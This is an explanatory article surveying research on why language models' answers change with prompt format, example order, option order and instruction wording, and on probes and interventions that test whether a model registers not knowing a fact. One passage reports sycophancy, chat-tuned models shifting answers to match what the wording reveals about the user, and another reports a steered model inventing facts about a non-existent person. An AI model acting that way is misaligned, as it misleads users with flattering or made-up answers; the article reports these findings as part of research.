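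Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 runs, so the researchers treated the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of many slot machines. Their program keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format. It draws a value at random from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more items, and updates that format's range. It uses half its runs to find the best format, then the rest to find the worst in the same way. With 51,200 runs, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

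Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) did not eliminate sensitivity to format. With 320 formats and one example in the prompt, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. With five examples, its maximum was still 84.1. The instruction-tuned Falcon 7B Instruct was sensitive too. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the same series as the first ChatGPT, was less sensitive, with a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. It was scored by matching the start of its written answer. This method produced larger spreads in the open models, so the comparison probably understates GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantage.

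The models barely agreed on which formats were better. When one format beat another in Llama 2 7B, it also did so in Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version was 61%. A developer therefore can't assume that a format that works well for one model will work well for another, and comparing two models in a single format may favour one of them by accident.

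These experiments tested mostly open models on few-shot classification tasks, which differ greatly from a conversation with ChatGPT. A chatbot user usually asks a question without giving solved examples and can understand an answer in any format.

### Changing the order

The order of the solved examples also affects accuracy. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders and tested base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. When the models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the level of random guessing.

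Larger models were less sensitive to example order on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 10.7 points for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters but 0.6 for the one with 175 billion. When separating subjective from objective sentences, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Good orders didn't transfer between models. One gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% in the next largest. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that it is difficult to find orders that work well everywhere.

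Researchers can reorder the options in a multiple-choice question even when the prompt contains no solved examples. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did this with GPT-4 and a later version of InstructGPT in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023). They used the right answers to look for the most and least favourable order for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the original order, followed by the range from the least to the most favourable orders.

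| Questions | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, range | InstructGPT, original | InstructGPT, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 |
| School chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 |
| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 |

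These ranges measure stability on individual questions. GPT-4 answered 71.7% of the common-sense questions correctly in every tested order and 5.4% incorrectly in every order. For the other 22.9%, whether it was right depended on the order.

The ranges come from arranging the options with the right answers in mind, which nobody does in ordinary use, so they do not show how much a user's score would vary. A program that always chose A would score about 25% on ordinary four-option questions, but 100% with the most favourable orders and 0% with the least favourable. InstructGPT's range on algebra is close to this pattern, and its original score there was only 8 points above random guessing.

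*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) reports a simpler test, in which the right answer was always D and the researchers swapped only the first two options. The swap affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy more than GPT-4's.

### Changing the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write paraphrases for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand, leaving an average of about 240 per task for simple language exercises and 175 for harder problems. For another 14 tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. In the main experiment, they tested each instruction on 100 items with 16 instruction-tuned open models.

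Small changes in wording had large and inconsistent effects. In a task that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46.

The researchers tested whether the best model under one instruction would also be the best under another. They measured this with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and approaches 0 as the rankings agree less. With hundreds of instructions, *W* is close to the average rank correlation between any two of them. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten language exercises and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder problems. On one of the harder problems, a model called T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another.

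Those two rankings come from the pair of instructions that disagreed most, so they show the worst case. A score based on 100 items also has a standard error of up to 5 points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar ability. The low values of *W* are stronger evidence because they summarize all the instructions for a task.

A smaller test included GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the researchers asked it to compare the length of two words and say which was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. When they asked which word had "a greater number of letters", adding quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 55% to 24%. They picked these examples for their large differences, but the results show that no simple rule about quotation marks would have improved accuracy on both prompts.

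Llama 2 Chat was also sensitive to the prompt. In 2024 work by Cao and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points higher with its best.

### How much of the effect comes from grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid grading. A program that looks for an exact string marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Another common method compares the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write a reply. This can misjudge a model that would have begun its reply with other words. If a new prompt changes how the model phrases its answers, either method can record lower accuracy even though the answers are just as good.

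The objection applies to the earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities, while Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on the harder problems and an official scoring script on the language exercises. Some of Sclar's results support the objection. When the researchers counted a reply as correct only if it began with the expected answer, the median spread in the open models rose to between 12 and 28 points, and many low scores came from replies that began with none of the valid options. On the stereotype task, this method reversed the effect of the colons. Accuracy was 61.2% with them and 33.2% without.

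To test the objection, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 prompt templates for each set of questions and ran them on seven chat-tuned models released in 2024 and 2025, using greedy decoding. They graded the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with another language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's scores under rigid grading ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

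The table shows what happened to the rankings of the four open models. For the last column, people graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each set.

| Questions | Average rank correlation between templates, rigid grading | Same, with a language model as judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
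| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Better grading therefore removed most of the variation in average accuracy on ARC-Challenge and made the rankings more consistent on all three sets. It made little difference on MATH, a set of maths problems, because the usual grading program already recognized equivalent expressions.

Hua and colleagues' evidence about individual answers is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Across six sets of questions, human judges gave the model's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was judged right. A few of these changes may come from inconsistent judging, but greedy decoding largely rules out random sampling as a cause. The 73% also includes questions the model got wrong under every template, so some of the consistent answers were no use to the person asking.

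Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. The template changed the result on 14% of the sampled questions, but average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A developer comparing benchmark scores could ignore such changes, but the template would sometimes determine whether a user asking a single question got the right answer.

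The templates also varied the instruction around the question and the format of the answer, but not the question itself, so the experiment does not cover the kind of rephrasing in OpenAI's example.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are still sensitive to some changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six sets. It includes a small open model for comparison.

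| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes within the text | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Both newer models handled extra characters much better than Llama did, but typos still reduced their accuracy. Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardize a question and make it easier. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may be worse than in ordinary use.

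Romanou and colleagues also measured stability on individual questions. They scored each answer as 1 or 0 and divided the variance of the scores into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to changes within the same question. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly under every wording and the other half correctly under half of the wordings. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The part within questions is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, two thirds of the total. In the study, this share reached half for some models.

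The researchers acknowledge that that share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each prompt only once. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly regardless of wording, this method would attribute all the variance to the prompts.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested open-ended requests, such as writing code or stories. They gave the model Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and another language model scored the replies from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between versions for instructions with higher average scores. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because one bad reply both lowers the average and increases the variation. If all 11 replies score 90, there is no variation, but if one scores 35 instead, the average drops to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Some versions also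 added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, which could explain worse replies to those versions.

No comparable test of factual accuracy seems to exist for models released in 2026. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes an experiment on dilemmas, such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat from the rain. The researchers ran 262 reworded prompts four times each and concluded that the models' choices were robust to these rewrites, though not necessarily to others. Because these dilemmas have no agreed right answer, the result doesn't show whether rewording a factual question can still turn a correct answer into a false one.

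## Tests of why wording matters

Perturbation experiments measure how often wording changes an answer, but they don't explain why. Researchers have studied several possible causes, including the model's training text, the format of the prompt, the instructions used in fine-tuning, and how well the model has learned the fact. Most of their tests used base models or small instruction-tuned ones, and many had the models classify texts rather than answer the kind of question people asked ChatGPT.

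### Familiar wording

A model may work better with prompts that resemble its training text. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) first looked for direct evidence of this. They searched the training data of OPT, a family of base models from Meta, for 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news article. Only nine appeared word for word, which was too few to analyze.

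They therefore turned to perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/10, the prompt's perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means the model could have predicted the prompt fairly well, which suggests that its training text contained similar phrases.

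For each task, the researchers wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, then expanded the set to between 94 and 178 by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by machine-translating them into other languages and back. On the news task, the largest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time when asked what "this piece of news" was regarding, and 71.2% of the time when asked for the most accurate label for the article. Across all the news prompts, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, so prompts that were more predictable to the model tended to produce more accurate answers.

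Other tasks gave weaker or opposite results. When the same model judged film reviews, prompts with higher perplexity tended to give the right label a slightly higher probability. In word translation, the correlation was between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine languages, partly because prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and worked better. Among those prompts alone, the correlation was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38.

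A comparison of OPT and BLOOM also suggests that a prompt's familiarity only partly explains how well it works. On average, the two models shared about 7 of their 10 most predictable prompts, but only about 3 of their 10 most accurate ones. If familiarity largely determined accuracy, the overlap among the most accurate prompts should be larger.

All of this evidence is correlational, and common phrasings may also be clearer. Gonen and colleagues did try choosing prompts by perplexity. The three most predictable (lowest-perplexity) prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points in OPT and 2.3 in BLOOM, but on news topics they lowered BLOOM's accuracy by 12.5 points.

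### A pull towards certain answers

A prompt can also make one answer more probable regardless of the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt's solved examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in the model's pretraining text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

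This tendency can produce false statements of fact. When the prompt contained four factual questions with their answers, the same model answered a new question with one of those four answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was the correct answer only 24.7% of the time. It also often named a common entity, such as "America", when the correct answer was a rare one.

To measure GPT-3's bias toward one label, the researchers kept the prompt but replaced the text to be judged with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" a probability of 50% each. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. To correct for this bias, the researchers divided each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the "N/A" input.

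Suppose a real review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative":

Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89

Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

The corrected answer is "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a lower probability with the review than with no review, so the review counted as evidence against "Positive". The correction raises the threshold for a "Positive" answer from 50% to 61.8%. Subtracting the empty-input probabilities instead of dividing by them gives the same threshold when there are two labels, but the two methods can choose different answers when there are more. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction for generated text.

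The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% when the prompt included four solved examples. The standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, the condition closest to a chat, and stayed at about 62% with four examples.

Researchers removed the model's bias towards certain labels without changing the model or the prompt, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation would. This bias could explain many of the large format effects in tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options, but not all of them, since some differences between formats remained after the correction.

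The size of the improvement also depends on the empty input. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% when the empty input was "the", but to 79.4% when it was "the man". The method assumes that every answer should be equally probable when the question has no content. This assumption suits a balanced set of labels, but if someone asks where an unnamed person was born, a large country is a better guess than a small one. The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the bias remains in a chatbot.

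### Instructions unlike those in the training data

Fine-tuning might make a model dependent on the phrasings it was trained on. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for more than 70 tasks. They compared these with instructions taken from the models' fine-tuning data. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over four groups of tasks.

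| Model | Instructions from the training data | New instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The average drop in these figures is 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives more than five. The drop varied greatly between tasks. On the MMLU exam questions, only one model lost more than a point, perhaps because the instructions students wrote for multiple-choice questions closely resembled the familiar ones. The two Alpaca models lost 14 to 16 points when they had to choose among several categories. In the Flan-T5 family, the drop did not shrink as models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

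In a further test on seven datasets, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5 11B an instruction from its training data that belonged to a completely different task. The model did better with this wrong instruction than with correct new ones written by students. The wrong instruction may have helped with the format, because it called for the right form of answer, such as a choice between categories. The main comparison also does not rule out that the students' instructions were less clear than those in the training data.

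The researchers then tried to remove the effect. They trained a small set of added parameters on paraphrased instructions, with a penalty whenever two paraphrases led to different output probabilities. This raised Alpaca 7B's accuracy with new instructions from 42.9% to 46.6% on one set of tasks. Training on the same paraphrases without the penalty added only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from training the model to treat paraphrases alike.

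An earlier study, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), casts doubt on whether models were using the meaning of instructions at all. The models had to judge whether one text follows from another. Some prompts explained the task properly, some described a different task, and some contained an irrelevant sentence, such as one about bonito flakes. The models were given a few dozen solved examples and learned about as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions.

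Most models did far worse when the prompt contained no extra sentence, so they were not simply ignoring it. The choice of answer words mattered even more. After 32 examples, a small model called ALBERT scored 22 points lower when it had to write "no" if one text followed from another and "yes" if it did not.

Solved examples show a model what the task is, so an instruction adds little once the model has seen them, but chatbot users rarely provide them. Without examples, only T0++, which had the broadest instruction training of the models tested, distinguished all the kinds of prompt. Even so, it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. It would have scored 52.7% if it had answered the question about grammar.

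Rewording can change a model's answer without changing how the model interprets the request. A familiar sentence may help because training linked it to a kind of task, and a paraphrase with the same meaning may lack that link.

### The writer that the wording suggests

Pretraining text comes from careful and careless writers, and the wording of a passage is evidence about which kind wrote it. A base model that predicts text well should use this evidence. If a question is worded like text from a conspiracy website, a false answer may be the more likely continuation, even if the model has also learned the true one.

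Suppose careful writers answer a question correctly 90% of the time and careless writers 20%. If formal wording makes it 80% likely that the answer comes from a careful writer, the probability of a true answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If sensational wording lowers that chance to 30%, the probability of a true answer falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, even though the model's store of facts is the same.

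Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call such a group of similar writers a persona. They first tested whether they could predict from the question alone if the model would answer truthfully. They gave Alpaca the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions and recorded the network's internal activity before it began to answer. A simple classifier trained on these records predicted whether the answer would be truthful better than chance, but far from reliably. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%.

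They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on the others. The training and test questions covered unrelated facts, so Alpaca could not learn the test answers from the training answers. As a control, they also trained it on ordinary questions from the TriviaQA and MS MARCO datasets. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers a separate set of misconceptions.

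| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, judged by the researchers | Other misconceptions, judged by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Alpaca seems to have learned a general way of answering, as the persona account predicts. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so the model could improve just by saying "no" more often. On the other misconceptions, training on true answers produced a gain of about 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. Training on false answers produced a much larger drop.

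To test whether the training text produces this behaviour, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on equations by four invented writers. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, two writers nearly always used the true meanings and the other two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no group of truthful writers. In the first version, the researchers could more easily predict from a network's internal activity whether its answer would be true.

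How far this applies to chatbots is less clear. Alpaca had learned to follow instructions from example answers but had not gone through RLHF. The researchers also did not reword any question to see whether a different persona would produce a different answer, which is the test needed for prompt sensitivity. They studied only falsehoods found in the training text, not falsehoods the model made up.

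Chat tuning trains a model to answer as the same assistant whoever is asking, which should make its answers depend less on the wording of a question. But chat-tuned models still show sycophancy, shifting their answers with what the wording reveals about the user, which suggests that the tuning does not remove this dependence.

### Answers that are nearly tied

The remaining explanation is that rewording changes an answer when the model knows it only weakly. Suppose a new wording multiplies the odds of a wrong answer against the right one by 1.5. If the model originally gave the right answer a probability of 52% and the wrong one 48%, the right answer drops to 42% and the wrong one becomes more likely. If the right answer started at 95%, it drops only to 93% and remains the more likely one.

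This explanation is compatible with the others. Familiar phrases, biased formats and the kind of writer a prompt suggests could all influence a chatbot's answer, while weak knowledge determines where that influence is enough to change the answer.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested models on 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on" should lead to the same television network. The models included BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. To make the task easier, the researchers limited its choices to a list of suitable answers.

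The larger BERT model gave matching answers for 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It completed 65.7% of the facts correctly under at least one wording, but only 29.5% under every wording. Whether the model was right therefore depended on the wording for roughly a third of the facts.

The model was consistent on 65.2% of pairs when at least one wording produced the right answer, and on 48.1% when none did. The weak-knowledge explanation predicts this difference. The method may understate it, because a model that keeps changing its guess has more chances to hit the right answer by luck, which would place some poorly known facts in the first group. But even in that group, the answers disagreed on about a third of the pairs, so one right answer is weak evidence that the model knew the fact well.

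More pretraining also reduced the effect of wording in RoBERTa, another word-filling model. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens, all fine-tuned on the same reasoning examples. Both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases rose with each increase in pretraining text. This fits the weak-knowledge explanation, but it also fits the familiarity explanation, because a larger body of text contains more ways of phrasing things.

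Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The correlation weakened to −0.55 with greedy decoding. Random sampling made sensitive inputs look even more sensitive, so they inferred that the competing answers to those inputs have similar probabilities. However, the correlation compares averages for whole models and prompts instead of individual questions. Two of the prompts also gave away the right answer, which would tend to make a model both accurate and stable.

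### Measuring the spread of meanings

The most direct way to look for nearly tied answers is to ask the same question many times. Like Nakkiran and colleagues in their calibration tests, Farquhar and colleagues group the sampled answers by meaning. They use another model for the grouping and then calculate the entropy of the groups. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If *p* is the share of answers in each group:

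semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If all ten answers have the same meaning, there is one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, even if the ten answers use ten different wordings. If the answers form groups of 4, 3 and 3, the calculation is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

This is almost the maximum for three groups, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. With a threshold between 0 and 1.09, a program could answer the first question and withhold an answer to the second.

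*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence in short answers and longer texts. A system could also use it to raise its accuracy by answering only some questions. The method needs no retraining, but it does need several answers to each question.

A wide spread of meanings would cause both confabulation and prompt sensitivity. In the 4, 3, 3 example, the groups contradict one another, so at most one can be right and at least 60% of the answers are wrong, though each may be fluent and specific. A user who asks once will therefore probably get a confabulation. Two answers to the same question would have the same meaning only 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time, and a new wording that shifted the probabilities slightly could make a different answer the most likely.

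Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when the same wording is run repeatedly. To confirm that it is linked to prompt sensitivity, researchers would have to measure it under one wording, then check whether the questions with the highest scores are also those whose answers change most when the question is paraphrased.

This explanation does not account for consistent errors. If a model repeats the same misconception ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times. Lack of knowledge can also produce a consistent error when the model makes the same guess every time, such as "red" for every question about a colour. Elazar and colleagues included a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, and it was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time.

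RLHF could make weak knowledge harder to detect in the same way. Anthropic's temperature experiment suggested that it can turn a 2-to-1 preference between two answers into one of nearly 6 to 1. Two samples would then agree about 75% of the time instead of 56%, so the model would look more certain and less sensitive to wording without knowing more.

### The rephrased question

In OpenAI's 2022 example, rephrasing the question changed the model's response from "I don't know" to a correct answer. Most of the experiments on wording did not let the model abstain, so applying their results to this case requires some extrapolation.

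The successful wording may have been closer to the text from which the model learned the fact. Or the first wording may have raised the probability of "I don't know" for any question, as some formats raise "Positive" for any review. An experimenter could test the second explanation by using the first wording to ask about many facts the model knows and counting how often it declines to answer. The empty-input correction would not distinguish the two explanations, because a chatbot should say it doesn't know when the question has no content.

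If OpenAI's contractors taught the model to abstain on the wrong questions, the first wording may also have resembled one of them. The persona explanation seems less promising here, because slightly rephrasing a question gives the model little new evidence about the writer, and ChatGPT's training had already fixed its role as an assistant.

If "I don't know" and the right answer were almost equally likely responses, that would explain why a slight change in wording was enough to switch between them. Chance can't be ruled out either, because OpenAI published neither the two wordings nor the number of attempts.

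A near tie can occur even when a model has learned the fact well. The model may give the same correct fact every time it answers but be evenly split over whether to answer, a decision that other researchers have tried to trace inside the network. To distinguish this from a poorly learned fact, an experimenter could run each wording many times, first as a normal question and then with an instruction that the model must answer.

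| Answers when the model may not abstain | What they suggest about the original change |
|---|---|
| Nearly all correct under both wordings | The model knew the fact, and the wording affected only whether it declined |
| Split between several answers under both wordings | The model knew the fact poorly, and the correct reply was partly luck |
| Mostly correct under the second wording only | The second wording helped the model recall the fact |

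## Studies of the network's internals: does the model register that it does not know?

A chatbot could invent a person's birthday because nothing inside the network distinguishes people it has learned about from people it hasn't. Or the network might register the difference but not use it when answering. Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to predict whether they would answer correctly. The results suggest that the information exists, but not that a model uses it this way. To find out whether it does, researchers have examined the computations inside the network.

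### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to later layers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether an answer is right. To train it, researchers record the activations for many answers and label each answer right or wrong.

A probe can predict a model's errors even if the model does not use the pattern the probe detects. For example, the activations might reflect how famous a person is. Models tend to be more accurate about famous people, so a probe could predict errors from fame alone, even if fame had no effect on whether the chatbot answered or declined.

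In an intervention, researchers keep the prompt the same, change the activations while the model is running, and observe the output. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is the pattern under study, they might compute:

new *h* = *h* + α*d*

α sets the strength of the change. If adding the pattern makes the model refuse, and adding random patterns of the same size does not, the pattern can cause a refusal. Removing the pattern tests whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. A probe changes nothing in the model, so it cannot support either claim.

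### What probes can detect

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B to tell true statements from false ones. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they compared five layers, and trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true, including when the model wrote the statement itself.

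Later tests found that this signal depends on the wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that Levinstein and Herrmann showed Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements. Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order, or translated statements into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 (0.5 is chance) on the original statements, but they did worse as the text became less predictable to the model. The study covered four model families, and the other models showed the same decline.

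Training new probes helps show why an old probe fails on new wording. The old probe might rely on the wrong pattern, but if a new one also fails, the activations themselves probably separate true from false less clearly. This could link confabulation to prompt sensitivity, although the study did not test whether the weaker signal changed the models' answers.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied models' free-form answers. Their probes worked best on the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on token probabilities. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. This earlier result matters more for abstention, because a chatbot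 usually has to decide whether to decline before it names an answer.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the token probabilities, which need no probe. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success and so recorded an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The networks therefore seem to contain several signals tied to particular skills rather than a single marker of truth.

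The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe rated highest. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, and on questions where it usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. In those cases the model's activations contained information about which answer was right, but that information had little influence on what the model wrote.

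### Recall or truth?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, whether or not the answer is true. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace, using the same kind of recall as it would for a correct answer. By contrast, a model that names Portland as the birthplace of a woman it learned nothing about has little to recall.

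To separate these errors, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. If the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the name. By this rule, 84% of the errors did not depend on such an association. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from a correct answer.

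| Signal | Errors without an association | Errors driven by an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detect errors without an association well, and these errors are the closer match to confabulation because the model has little knowledge to draw on. But page views predict these errors nearly as well without any access to the network, so much of what a probe detects may be how familiar the subject is.

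The difference also affected how well the model learned to decline questions. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it to decline questions that had produced errors not driven by an association, while keeping its correct answers to other questions. It then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to decline questions that had produced association-driven errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

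### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used interventions to test whether familiarity affects refusals. They studied mainly Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a layer's activations down into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognize what activates a particular feature.

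The researchers asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and almost never on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers, and they did so for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". A spelling mistake can therefore cause the network to process a familiar name as an unknown one, which is one way a trivial change in a prompt could produce an "I don't know".

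These features came from the base model, so the researchers could test whether chat tuning had made use of something pretraining had already produced. They asked the chat-tuned model 100 questions about unknown names while adding features to its activations, and used ten random features for comparison. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost every question. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model made up an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

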